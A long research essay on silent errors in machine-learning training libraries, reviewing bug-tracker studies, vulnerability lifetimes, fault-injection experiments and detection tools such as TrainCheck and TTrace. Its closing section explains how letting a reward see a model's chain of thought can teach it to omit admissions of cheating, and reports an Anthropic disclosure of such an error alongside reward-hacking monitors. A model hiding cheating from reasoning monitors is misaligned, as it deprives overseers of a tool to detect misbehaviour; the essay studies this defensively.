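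More computer science papers probably contain a serious mistake in their analysis than these statistics suggest. An error is counted only if somebody notices it and traces it to the code, the authors or the journal decide to retract the paper, and the notice gives the reason. Suppose that code errors spoil 5% of the papers in one field and people notice one in 20 of those errors, while in another field they spoil 0.5% and people notice half. If everything else is equal, both fields will have the same number of retractions, although the first has ten times as many wrong papers.

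Retractions therefore give only a lower bound on the number of wrong papers, and that bound is far below any plausible figure. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts retractions at 0.02 to 0.04% of all articles and compares this with estimates that 40% or more of the literature is unreliable. The retraction rate is probably even lower in machine learning than in most fields, because much of its work circulates as preprints, and Shepperd and Yousefi note that preprint archives may have no formal procedure for retracting anything.

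The spreadsheet program Excel turns some gene names into dates, and a team of Australian researchers checked for this error in the gene lists attached to nearly 3,600 genetics papers. About one paper in five had such errors, according to Legally Sociable's *When software*, a blog post on the study. That is hundreds of times the retraction rate. Many of these errors probably made no difference to the conclusions, but unlike a collection of retraction notices, the study had a defined set of papers, a clear test and a count of how many failed it.

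### Where training code differs

We can't assume that any of these rates apply to TRL or DeepSpeed. Training code has features that affect how many errors programmers make, how many go uncorrected and how much each one matters. Some of these features make errors a bigger problem, while others make them a smaller one.

Randomness helps hide errors, because a small drop in performance from a bug looks like an unlucky seed. When Limozin and colleagues fixed the loss calculation alone, the gain was about as large as the standard deviation between seeds. A researcher would need about 17 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual significance level, and few people could do that many. The optimizer error was large enough to detect with three runs of each version. Randomness therefore hides small errors much better than large ones, which gives some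 support to the third view.

The lack of a known right answer has a similar effect, but seismic processing shares that problem with most of the sciences in which people write programs to find out something new. Training differs because later batches can partly make up for a bad update, whereas a seismic package passes its data through each step once, so an error in one step carries into the next. Training code should therefore produce fewer absurd results per error than Hatton's packages did, and more results that are only somewhat worse than they should be.

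Frequent changes probably raise the number of errors. Hatton notes that while developers kept improving one seismic package, its output agreed with its own earlier output to only one or two significant figures, hardly better than the agreement between rival packages. Training libraries change constantly, and DeepSpeed's dropped gradients came from a fix for a different problem.

People argue most about whether heavy reuse protects software from errors. Jeffrey recommends widely used, well-tested programs to avoid mistakes like Chang's. Soergel replies, in effect, that Linus's Law may hold for people who read and test code but not for those who merely run it, citing Shellshock, a security flaw that remained for 25 years in a program installed on a large share of the world's computers. Each is right about a different kind of error. The Shape of Code's *many coding mistakes are not immediately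 detectable* (2020) describes an experiment that counted how many inputs a program could process before each fault appeared. Some faults needed far more inputs than others. More use exposes these rare faults sooner, provided somebody can recognise a wrong output.

People know about the bugs in BLOSUM62 and the brain-imaging software because these tools were important enough for someone to check eventually. A script with three users may have worse errors that nobody will ever find, so these cases are not evidence that popular code is worse than obscure code.

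Reusing code changes how errors are distributed. Suppose that 100 research groups each write their own training code, and each has a 5% chance of a serious error. About five papers will be wrong, and their results may stand out because the other 95 are right. If all 100 groups use one library with the same 5% chance of a serious error, the expected number of wrong papers is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all of them are. If all of them are wrong, comparing the papers with each other would not reveal the error.

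### Auditing a random sample

Better evidence would require checking code that nobody had reason to suspect. Auditors could randomly sample releases of the main training libraries from, say, a three-year period and run a fixed set of tests on each one. For many calculations, including gradient accumulation and the KL penalty of a two-answer model, the right answer is known or easy to work out. For the others, auditors could run the same training in two independently written libraries and check that the results agree (cross-framework comparison).

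If an audit of 60 releases found no errors, the true share of faulty releases would probably be below 5%. If it found errors in 12, the share would probably be between 12 and 32%. These ranges assume that releases are independent, but the same error can persist across releases, as DeepSpeed's did for a year and a half. The auditors would therefore have to sample several libraries and count distinct errors as well as faulty releases. They would also have to choose the settings at random, since the same version of DeepSpeed was correct without CPU offloading and wrong with it.

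An audit misses errors too, but two teams working separately could estimate how many. If one found 12 errors and the other found 10, with six in common, the second team would have caught half of the errors the first team found. The second team's 10 would then presumably be about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so both would have missed about four. Since programmers tend to overlook the same things, as Hatton's clusters suggest, the real total would probably be higher.

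The code's history would then show how old each error was, and rerunning a few standard experiments with and without the error would show how much it changed the results. Finding that most errors were a few weeks old would support Raymond, but if many were years old, that would count against him, and the reruns would show whether those errors mattered. For a library used in safety training, the reruns should test refusals and honesty as well as mathematics.

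## What issue trackers show, and what they cannot

An audit like that would take money and GPU time, but anyone can read an issue tracker for free. Researchers often use trackers to study how quickly a community deals with errors, because most resolved reports have an opening date, a closing date and a link to the fix. People who think wide use exposes errors expect the time between those dates to be short, but so can people who think silent errors survive wide use, because they believe most of the delay comes before anybody opens an issue.

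### Bugs in distributed training code

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs, of which 168 were in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and nine in Megatron-LM. All three libraries split training across many GPUs. The team selected closed issues that were labelled "bug" and linked to a merged pull request. Two researchers classified each bug by symptom and cause, and a third settled their disagreements.

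The three most common symptoms were crashes, "incorrect functionality" and build failures, where the software does not compile or install. Hangs were the rarest. "Incorrect functionality" means the program runs normally but gives wrong output, so it is the category closest to silent errors. In one such case, Colossal-AI's data loader kept supplying the same prompts. Because of a bug, DeepSpeed updated the learning rate only after the optimizer had taken its step, so the optimizer still used the default rate. Users noticed both problems and maintainers fixed them, as Raymond would predict.

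Most repairs were small. About 48% of the bugs needed changes to no more than ten lines of code, and 20% needed more than 50. Only 6% both stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments. Yu and colleagues use these numbers to estimate difficulty, since nobody recorded how many hours developers spent on each bug. The numbers fit Raymond's claim that the fix will be obvious to someone.

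They are weaker evidence about neglect. An ignored report would probably look like an issue left open for a year with two comments, which would not be among the 6%. A small fix can also end a long-standing and damaging error, as it did with the dropped gradients that Limozin and colleagues found in DeepSpeed.

Finding the cause was often harder than fixing it. Almost every type of cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so developers could learn little from a symptom about where to look. In one case, DeepSpeed users saw warnings from a feature they had switched off. The person who reported this suspected the warning code, but other developers found that the GPUs were exchanging data in the wrong 16-bit format, which produced infinite gradients.

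Another bug appeared only when someone trained a large model on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs with 1,024 gigabytes of ordinary memory. A user with less hardware tried to reproduce it, but the program stalled for an hour and the bug did not appear. Raymond's parallel search works less well here because few of a library's many users have the hardware to take part.

### Silent errors on the Keras and PyTorch trackers

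Two other studies looked only at silent errors. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* started with 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most users work with directly. Three reviewers read each report and kept the 77 (about 7%) that described a silent bug developers had confirmed, reproduced and fixed.

Wrong calculations accounted for 30% of the 77, wrong parameter settings for 21%, misleading messages for 19% and faulty saving or loading of models for 13%. One of the wrong calculations was another mean of means. With three examples and a batch size of two, the last batch had only one example, so if the two batches had average losses of 10 and 9, Keras reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. Unlike the error in Transformers, this one affected only the displayed loss, not training.

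The reviewers rated each bug's impact from 1 (the display only) to 4 (completely different results). Thirteen of the wrong calculations reached level 4, as did six of the bugs in saving and loading. In one of these six, a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. Thirteen of the misleading messages were at level 1, including a progress bar that filled the screen with equals signs. Some silent bugs are therefore as harmless as the third view suggests, but the study's reviewers judged that most changed what the program was supposed to do.

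Mistakes in processing, logic or algorithms, such as a mask that the model fails to apply, caused 76% of the silent bugs with an identifiable repair, compared with 35% of TensorFlow bugs of all kinds in an earlier study. None of the silent bugs came from missing imports or memory errors, presumably because those tend to stop the program.

The study also surveyed 103 developers, of whom 73% considered silent bugs more of a problem than crashes and hangs. Only 45% said they had encountered a wrong calculation, but they could report only the ones they had noticed. One wrote of a wrong parameter setting, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". The team had emailed more than 4,000 people, so those who replied may have had worse experiences than most.

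Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied bugs in the PyTorch compiler, which is meant to make programs run faster without changing their results. Of the 1,582 closed issues they found about compiler bugs from a two-year period, 253 (16%) reported wrong output. They then removed 93 that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and ten without a clear cause, which left 116.

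Some of those 93 unconfirmed reports may reflect design choices rather than errors, since the developers replied that the compiler was behaving as expected. The 93 reports make up more than a third of the complaints about wrong output, but they also include issues that developers simply closed without a fix, so the share of real design choices must be smaller.

About 38% of the 116 confirmed bugs came from translating individual operations into faster code, 34% from managing memory and 20% from misreading the user's program. In one example, a program should have returned the numbers 2 to 7 in order, one per call. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler failed to detect that a counter had changed and reused an old copy of the program. Li and colleagues also describe a compiler bug that stopped OLMo, a large language model, from converging during training.

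PyTorch's developers take these bugs seriously. Of 296 issues they marked as high priority in one year, 57 concerned wrong output from the compiler and 58 concerned compiler crashes.

The share of silent errors on a tracker depends on how easily users can notice them as well as on how many there are. A user who suspects the compiler can turn it off, run the same program again and compare the results. Keras users seldom have such an easy check. We therefore can't conclude from the 7% and the 16% that the compiler has more silent errors than Keras.

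### What users of reinforcement learning libraries report

Pan searched 7,075 issues and discussions from seven reinforcement learning libraries, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, and found 48 users who described a training failure in one of their own runs. Of these, 23 described a collapse, such as a reward that dropped to zero or a loss that was no longer a number, without naming a cause. Twelve named the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the trainer and those computed by the text generator, and three said the KL penalty kept growing.

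To check for failures that the keyword search had missed, Pan also read 250 random unflagged threads and found none. It is therefore likely that at most about 1.2% of the unflagged threads, or roughly 80, contain one. Even with those, fewer than 2% of all threads would describe a training failure. Pan searched for problems that a new training method might solve, not for faulty code, so 48 is not a count of bugs. Most of the reported failures were dramatic, and a run that finished a few points too low would probably not have been included. In Pan's collection, 218 research papers proposed methods to deal with rewards that are too sparse to learn from, but none of the flagged threads named that problem.

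Maintainers' attention is also limited. Pan found 28 unmerged pull requests that proposed a published method. Seventeen were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone who had merged code in that project before. A proposed feature is less urgent than a bug, so these delays are probably longer than those for bug reports. Still, scheduled clean-ups closed eight of 20 requests for methods for inactivity, and a bot similarly marked the correct diagnosis of the gradient accumulation error as stale.

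A public dataset on Hugging Face contains comments from TRL's tracker between April 2020 and July 2025. In January 2025, a maintainer who was testing vLLM as the text generator wrote that its numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect, with much worse results in the default 16-bit format. The maintainer guessed that generation had become noisier and temporarily set the precision to 32 bits. This was probably an early observation of the precision mismatch that Dirhoussi and colleagues explained in 2026, but it appeared in a thread about something else, so the thread's opening and closing dates provide no information about the error.

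Another comment from the same week helps explain why users may miss errors in GRPO. The maintainer noted that the advantages average to zero, leaving only the KL penalty in the loss, and concluded that training just minimises the penalty. The loss's value does reduce to the penalty, but its gradient still depends on the advantages. A user watching the loss curve would learn almost nothing about whether the model was learning from the reward.

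Some practitioners keep lists of faults. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, catalogues failures from runs on one or a few GPUs, with chapters on traps in the frameworks and on a masking bug that silently ruins SFT. Verma describes the published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked", and reports one run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Readers can look up a symptom, such as outputs that change after a speed-up, and find a likely cause. This is useful to someone whose run is visibly failing, but one person's catalogue can't show how common each fault is, or how long it was in a library before anyone noticed it.

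### How a fast tracker can hide old errors

All these studies begin with a report. The Keras study measured the end of the repair interval carefully. One issue closed in August 2020, but a user had considered the problem solved in June, so the team counted to June. The interval still started when somebody opened the issue, however long the bug had already been in the code.

Suppose that a new library contains 100 errors, of which 90 cause crashes and ten are silent. Users report every crash within a few weeks, but the silent errors take four years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery every month. Maintainers fix each reported error in five days. After one year, users will have found about two of the ten silent errors, since 1 − e^(−1/4) is 22%. The tracker will then list 92 fixed bugs, 2% of them silent, with a typical repair time of five days, while eight silent errors remain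 in the library.

If the developers had made no silent errors, the tracker would show 90 fixed bugs and the same repair time, so a researcher could hardly tell that library from the one with silent errors. Fixing errors in one day instead of five would not help much either, because errors last an average of four years and would last only four days less.

The known cases show how this kind of study misses real errors. Nobody fixed DeepSpeed's dropped gradients until April 2026, so a 2025 study of resolved bugs could not have included them. The early warning about them was also a comment under a pull request, not an issue. The October 2024 report on TRL's tracker about gradient accumulation lacked the "bug" label that Yu and colleagues required.

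Research on security flaws suggests how the two delays compare. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, and that the community then took 4.4 weeks to release a fix. GitHub warns that the first number is probably too high, because it counted from the oldest version that might be affected. Even if the true delay were only a quarter as long, discovery would still take more than 90% of the total time.

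### Errors dated from the code's history

A better method measures an error's lifetime from the change that introduced it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) did this for 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. It estimated when developers had added each flaw and measured the time until its fix, after checking the method on 1,171 flaws with known origins. The average lifetime was about four years.

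The average lifetime of a flaw varied from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Both have many users, so wide use alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. Such a distribution with a mean of four years implies that developers fix 22% of flaws within a year and half within 2.8 years, while 8% last more than ten. It also implies that a flaw that has survived five years is no more likely to be fixed in the following year than a new one.

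Other studies also find that many vulnerabilities last for years. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, 2023) found that half remained unfixed for more than a year. Developers with heavy workloads introduced most of them, often during maintenance, which is also when the DeepSpeed error arose. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that vulnerabilities were lasting longer even though community engagement had probably grown. That seems to contradict Linus's Law, but it could also reflect the age of the projects, since a flaw can't be older than the code that contains it. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes closely tracked the age of a project's code.

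Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed about 125,000 bugs of all kinds in Linux, the system that inspired Raymond's argument. The average lifetime was 2.1 years, but the median was 0.7 years, and developers fixed 57% of the bugs within a year. About one in seven lasted five years or more. Most bugs were short-lived, as Raymond would expect, but a long-lived minority raised the average.

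Harder-to-see bugs tended to be in that minority. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations happen to coincide, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for attempts to use a null pointer, which usually cause a crash. One networking bug lasted 19 years. A developer had introduced it while fixing a different fault, and reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running a particular test in a loop.

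Qu's data came from lines that Linux developers add when they fix a bug. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* explains that each line begins with "Fixes:" and names the change that caused the bug. Only 28% of the changes that mention a fix have such a line, and Qu thinks the tagged ones tend to concern the more serious bugs.

The tag also complicates comparisons over time. Qu reports that developers fixed none of the bugs from 2010 within a year, compared with 69% of those from 2022, and calls this real progress. The zero is hard to believe. If few developers used the tag in 2010, the data would leave out bugs fixed quickly and include only those that were still open when tagging became common.

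These lifetimes can't be applied directly to training libraries. Ordinary users seldom notice either vulnerabilities or silent errors, but attackers and security researchers search for vulnerabilities, while few people search for wrong gradients. However, a wrong gradient affects every run with the relevant settings, so each of those runs is a chance to notice it. It is unclear which difference matters more.

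### Measuring discovery time for silent errors

Researchers could settle the disagreement over speed by using the training libraries' history to measure how long silent errors took to be discovered. Nobody appears to have done this. They would collect known silent errors from release notes, pull requests, comments and issues labeled "bug". For each error, they would write a small test with a known answer, such as one using two micro-batches of 10 and 90 tokens. Then they would run the test on a version halfway through the library's history and keep halving the range until they found the change that made the test fail. Ten runs are enough to search about 1,000 versions.

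They would record when the error first appeared in a release, when somebody first identified it in public and when maintainers fixed it. The last two dates need to be separate because the lifetimes in the Linux and vulnerability studies combine the time taken to find an error with the time taken to fix it. A sample of crashes from the same libraries would provide a comparison.

If wide use exposes errors, users should find silent errors sooner in popular settings than in obscure ones. If silent errors persist despite wide use, they should take far longer to find than crashes, even in popular settings. Reruns with and without each error, as in the audit, would show how much that error mattered.

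A modest sample would be informative. If discovery times roughly follow an exponential distribution, 25 errors with an average discovery time of two years would give a margin of error of about ten months. The average would still be too low because it would omit errors that nobody has found. Only an audit of randomly chosen releases could find some of those.

Maintainers could make later studies much easier by adopting the "Fixes:" tag. It takes one line per repair, and a developer who has just diagnosed an error often knows which change caused it. Researchers may be unable to reconstruct that link years later. In the Keras study, the team could precisely identify the fixing change for only 29 of the 77 silent bugs.

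## Which checks notice an error that leaves training running

An issue tracker contains only errors that somebody noticed, and most people judge a training run by its curves and the finished model's score. The three views differ on what the curves and scores would reveal. If wide use finds errors, a harmful one should eventually lower a score that somebody is watching. If silent errors persist despite wide use, the scores must often look normal. People who think most errors matter little would add that a model with normal scores has probably not been harmed.

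Researchers can test this by planting faults in working code and recording which checks pick them up.

### Faults planted between a simulator and a trainer

*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) studies silent faults, which leave training running, in simulated robots. One program, the environment, simulates the robot and sends the trainer an observation and a reward at every step. The trainer, a second program, sends back an action for the robot and learns from the rewards. The four tasks were controlling a pendulum, running, hopping, and pushing an object with a seven-joint arm.

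Gou and Lu altered these messages in up to 23 ways. For example, one fault replaced observations with zeros, another delivered the previous step's reward, and another reported that an episode had ended when it hadn't. They applied each fault to a single value in the whole run, to 1% of the values, or to all of them, and added two more levels on the pendulum task. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 900 faulty runs.

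One ordinary check on the learning curves required the reward to rise by a fixed amount during training. A second compared the final reward with those of ten fault-free runs and raised an alarm if it was more than three standard deviations from their average. When a fault affected no more than 10% of the values, the first check caught at most 10% of the runs on any task, and the second at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the first check caught only 33 to 48% of the runs.

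Variation between seeds explains most of this. On the running task, changing one value moved the final reward by a median of 85 points, but the standard deviation between seeds in fault-free runs was 146 points.

Of the 900 runs, 728 passed both checks. A bad policy (the trained rule for choosing actions) could still have produced a good curve, so Gou and Lu ran each finished policy for 50 episodes in a fault-free simulator. Of the 728 policies, 723 scored in the normal range (no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average). The other five, all on the pendulum task, may just have had unlucky seeds.

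This result supports the view that most errors matter little, but less strongly than it seems to. The 728 runs had already passed two tests of reward, so most of them were likely to pass a third. Three standard deviations is also a wide margin. DeepSpeed's dropped gradients would have fallen outside it, since they lowered Qwen's score by about five points and the standard deviation between seeds was below one. But that check needs correct runs for comparison, and the mixed-policy researchers didn't know they lacked them. Repeating a faulty run with new seeds would only have produced more low scores close to the first.

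A good policy also doesn't guarantee that the log is right. When a fault replaced every reward with zero, the pendulum log showed a total reward of 0, the best possible, but the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The first check caught this because the logged reward never rose. Gou and Lu point out that if a reward or logging fault affects only one of two methods in a comparison, it will look like a difference between the methods.

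The check that worked was a step ledger. Code around the simulator records everything the simulator receives and returns, code on the trainer's side does the same, and a program compares the two records step by step. Gou and Lu used a ledger on three of the tasks. It caught all 585 faulty runs, located the first wrong value in each, and raised no alarm in 81 runs without such a fault. On the pendulum task, it added a median of 3% to the training time.

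The perfect score follows from the definition, because Gou and Lu count something as a boundary fault only if the two sides' records differ. The experiment is useful because it showed that a ledger adds little overhead and raises no false alarms, without needing a correct run for comparison. The ledger also worked when the simulator and the trainer ran on different computers. Comparing the final weights with those of a correct run is useless in that setup because the computers round differently.

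In version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, one setting made the statistics leave out the first reward of nearly every episode, and training carried on as usual. Other developers had reported boundary or logging faults in five libraries that train several agents together.

Gou and Lu chose the faults themselves and tested them on small simulated tasks, with one trainer and three seeds. The tasks gave frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu warn that faults might do more damage where rewards are sparse. That warning probably applies to language models, which often get a single score for a whole answer. A ledger also covers only what passes between two programs. DeepSpeed lost its gradients inside the trainer, so the messages on both sides would have matched.

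### Rules inferred from healthy runs

Some automated checks inspect the trainer's internals. For *Training with Confidence* (2025), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues first collected 88 silent errors with known causes. About a third were in users' code and another third in the training frameworks.

One of the errors affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that took 384 GPUs three and a half months to train. Some of its layers were small enough for several GPUs to keep full copies, which should have stayed identical. Because of a bug in DeepSpeed, only the first GPU applied gradient clipping (a cap on the size of the gradient) to these layers, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating something else.

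The loss curve could not reveal this error, but a check that copies of the same weights were equal could. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that finds rules for such checks automatically. It records what happens in programs that people believe to be correct, such as official tutorials, and looks for relations that always hold under particular conditions, along with those conditions. It then checks new training runs for violations.

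Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step. Monitors that looked for odd patterns in quantities such as loss and accuracy caught two, both in cases where the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck also helped explain six open reports about DeepSpeed and Hugging Face's Accelerate library.

The tool usually slows training by less than 2%, and false alarms are rare for any one rule. But it checks many rules at once, so a user may still have to sort through a long list. In one of the six new cases, it reported 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine.

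TrainCheck infers its rules from healthy examples, which is a weakness for shared libraries because the examples run on those libraries too. If every example uses a version of DeepSpeed that drops gradients, the rules will be based on runs that drop gradients. TrainCheck also stores a fingerprint of each array of numbers instead of the numbers themselves, so it can detect that two copies differ but not that a loss of 1.50 should have been 1.10. One of the two errors it missed involved gradient accumulation, where the library miscounted the training steps and stopped training too early.

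### One training step against a reference

*TTrace* checks a distributed training program against a single-GPU reference version, which is simpler and so less likely to contain mistakes. The tool runs both for one training step with the same initial weights and data, then compares their intermediate results layer by layer.

Two correct programs will still differ slightly because of rounding, so the tool first estimates how large that difference should be. It runs the reference twice, the second time with inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error, and measures how much the results change. In the two bugs the paper examines closely, the discrepancies were around 100 times the size of a rounding error, so they were easy to tell apart from rounding.

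The tool caught 11 known silent errors in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and a companion library, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Two of the known errors scaled the loss wrongly when several GPUs shared the work, similar to the mean-of-means error. In one of the paper's tests, the tool took 54 seconds to detect an error that used the wrong word embeddings. Someone watching the loss curve would have waited 6 hours and 40 minutes to see a 3% discrepancy.

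Amazon uses a broader system of this kind before it trains newly released models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed a check for stable training. In one of these runs, the framework had transposed 32 weight matrices while loading the model. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the run passed because the loss fell during training.

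Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, and full training runs were the first to find only one. Because these were real errors in language-model training, they are more direct evidence for the second view than faults planted in a pendulum simulation. But they came from code for brand-new models, and older code probably has fewer such errors.

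Some of the problems could change how a model behaves with users. For one model, the loss mask left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. The loss fell as usual because the model was still learning from the rest of each conversation.

One of Amazon's checks recalculates the average loss and the weight update at higher precision and compares them with the framework's results. Where rounding tolerances could hide an error, the check also plants a fault in a copy of its own input and reports a pass only if it catches that fault. But a reference calculation is useful only if it is separate from the code it checks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in model code that the framework shares with the reference will go undetected.

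### Tests before training

*torchtest2* runs 18 checks on a single batch before training starts, usually in about a second, and needs no healthy examples or reference run. One check confirms that every trainable weight changes after an update. Another replaces one example in the batch and confirms that the outputs for the others stay the same. This check exposed a bug in a published image model whose predictions depended on which other images were in the batch.

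The tool caught 78% of planted bugs in a test on 191 models of types that weren't used to develop it. Checking that the model can memorise one batch, as is often advised, caught 22%.

The tool does much worse on real silent errors, because most of them are outside the model. The developer had planted bugs of the kinds the tool was designed to find, so the results on them are little evidence of how common those kinds are. Similarly, the perfect score of Gou and Lu's ledger on boundary faults doesn't show how many real errors are boundary faults.

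### Two libraries with the same mistake

Cross-framework comparison avoids some of these problems because it covers all of training. Limozin and colleagues used it to confirm their fix to OpenRLHF.

In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) compared programs that had even less in common. One used PyTorch and the other used numbat, a framework written in Zig. Both fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 168,574 clinical questions and answers. Over 42 evaluations, their losses on new data differed by 0.134% on average. The comparison exposed 17 faults that developers had missed while working with a single implementation. Because two programs can agree this closely, even a 1% gap would be worth investigating.

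Agreement between libraries is weaker evidence that they are correct when they share ideas or code. According to Limozin and colleagues, OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and early versions of verl all contained the mean-of-means error. verl's developers fixed it in November 2025. Before then, someone who compared verl with OpenRLHF could have found that their losses agreed closely even though both were wrong, especially if both runs divided the batch the same way. The KL penalty has the same problem. The pseudocode in the GRPO paper differentiates the wrong estimate, so any two libraries that follow it will agree while both being wrong.

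Programmers can make the same mistakes without copying each other. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

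Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Most of the inputs that caused any failure made only one version fail, so comparing the versions would still have exposed most of the failures.

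Comparing frameworks can miss many more errors when one has borrowed code from another. Suppose two libraries each have a 5% chance of containing a particular mistake. If the chances are independent, both will contain it 0.25% of the time. But if a mistake in one library raises the chance that the other has it to 50%, both will contain it 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. Researchers therefore learn more from a second library with a different history than from one that borrowed its loss function from the first.

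### The four known errors

The table matches these checks to the four errors described in the sections on the three views. Only the entries marked "tested" are based on a recorded case. The others are inferences from how each check works.

| Check | Loss normalization | Dropped micro-batches | KL gradient | Precision mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curve, with no correct run to compare | No (tested) | No (tested) | No (tested) | Only on a very easy task (tested) |
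| Step ledger between text generator and trainer | No | No | No | Yes, if it records both programs' probabilities |
| Rules from healthy runs (TrainCheck) | No | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| One step against a reference (TTrace, Plumbline) | Likely | Likely | No, if the reference uses the same formula | Unlikely |
| Tests of the model before training (torchtest2) | No | No | No | No |
| Cross-framework comparison | Yes, if the other library is correct (tested) | Yes (tested) | No, if both follow GRPO's pseudocode | Only if the other library avoids the mismatch |
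| Small case with a known answer | Yes (tested) | Yes, with three or more micro-batches | Yes (tested) | Yes (tested) |

The KL gradient error is the hardest of the four to catch by comparing programs, because the mistake is in the published method. Tang and Munos found it by deriving the correct gradient and testing it on a toy problem.

A ledger of what each side sent and received would not reveal the precision mismatch, because the text generator's probabilities reach the trainer unchanged. The ledger would also have to include the trainer's own probability for each token, which should be nearly the same as the generator's before the weights change.

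Tests on small cases with known answers, such as the reward for short answers in TRL, catch these errors best and take almost no compute. But the developer has to choose the right case, and may not think to test for a kind of error they don't suspect. The loss error doesn't show up when micro-batches are of equal length, and a test with only two micro-batches might have missed the dropped gradients.

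### The same experiment on a language model

None of these studies measured whether an error made a language model less safe. Researchers could test this by repeating Gou and Lu's experiment on a library such as TRL or OpenRLHF, planting the four known errors and two data-handling mistakes (a wrong chat template and a mask that includes the user's words in the loss). Testing each fault in 1%, 10% and all of the updates, with three seeds per combination, would take 54 faulty runs, plus ten fault-free runs for comparison.

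A pendulum run took Gou and Lu about 16 seconds, and fine-tuning a language model takes far longer. Starting with a model of less than a billion parameters would shorten the runs, and the researchers could then retest the most harmful faults on a larger model. At least some of the runs should use a reward model trained on human preferences, because the KL penalty matters more in that setting than in training on mathematics.

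The researchers would apply every check in the table to every run, then test the finished models on mathematics, honesty, refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. The tests would have to be large. With 1,000 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. A test of that size could detect a fall to 90% but not to 94%.

If the models that passed the ordinary checks behaved as safely as the fault-free ones, that would support the third view with evidence about safety, which is now missing. If their mathematics scores stayed normal but they refused fewer harmful requests, a good mathematics score would be poor evidence that safety training had worked, however many people had obtained one.

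The researchers should also set their thresholds before the first run, as Gou and Lu did. Measuring four outcomes for each of 54 faulty runs would give 216 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 11 of them would look like harm or improvement even if none of the faults had any effect.

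## Whether company teams do better with their own training code

The errors described so far were in open code, which anyone can read but few people have a duty to check. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their own training code private and pay staff to make sure it works. If those teams catch safety-relevant errors that volunteers miss, the main problem with shared libraries may be that too few people are paid to check them, which more funding could fix.

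The best evidence comes from a mistake that both companies made. Contrary to their own aims, their code let a model's reward depend on its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering.

### Why a reward should ignore the reasoning

Developers monitor chains of thought because a model that is about to cheat will often write down its plan. For example, a model that has to calculate the figures in a spreadsheet might copy them from an old file instead. It might mention the copying in its reasoning in one attempt and not in another, yet produce identical spreadsheets. A grader given only the spreadsheet scores both attempts the same. A grader that is also given the reasoning will probably give a lower score to the attempt that mentions the copying, and training then makes the model less likely to disclose cheating in its reasoning. The model could also raise its score by doing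 the calculation, but leaving out a sentence is easier.

The training curves would look normal. The reward would rise, and the transcripts would seem to improve because fewer of them contain an admission. Most silent errors make a model somewhat worse, but this one can also spoil a tool developers use to find the model's problems.

The harm depends on the grader. If a program only compares a number with the correct answer, also giving it the reasoning makes no difference. A language model that judges overall quality is more likely to react to a stated intention to cheat.

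Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small reinforcement learning experiments in which penalizing a model for mentioning a certain form of cheating in its output also removed mentions of it from the chain of thought.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which judge quality, so it could have influenced their scores. The error also affected two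 earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic staff examined the training tasks in advance for flaws in the reward, and an automated monitor checked episodes during training. When staff tested a key part of the monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, it reliably flagged about 90% of them. But these checks were for bad tasks and bad behaviour, not for errors such as an extra piece of text passed to the reward code.

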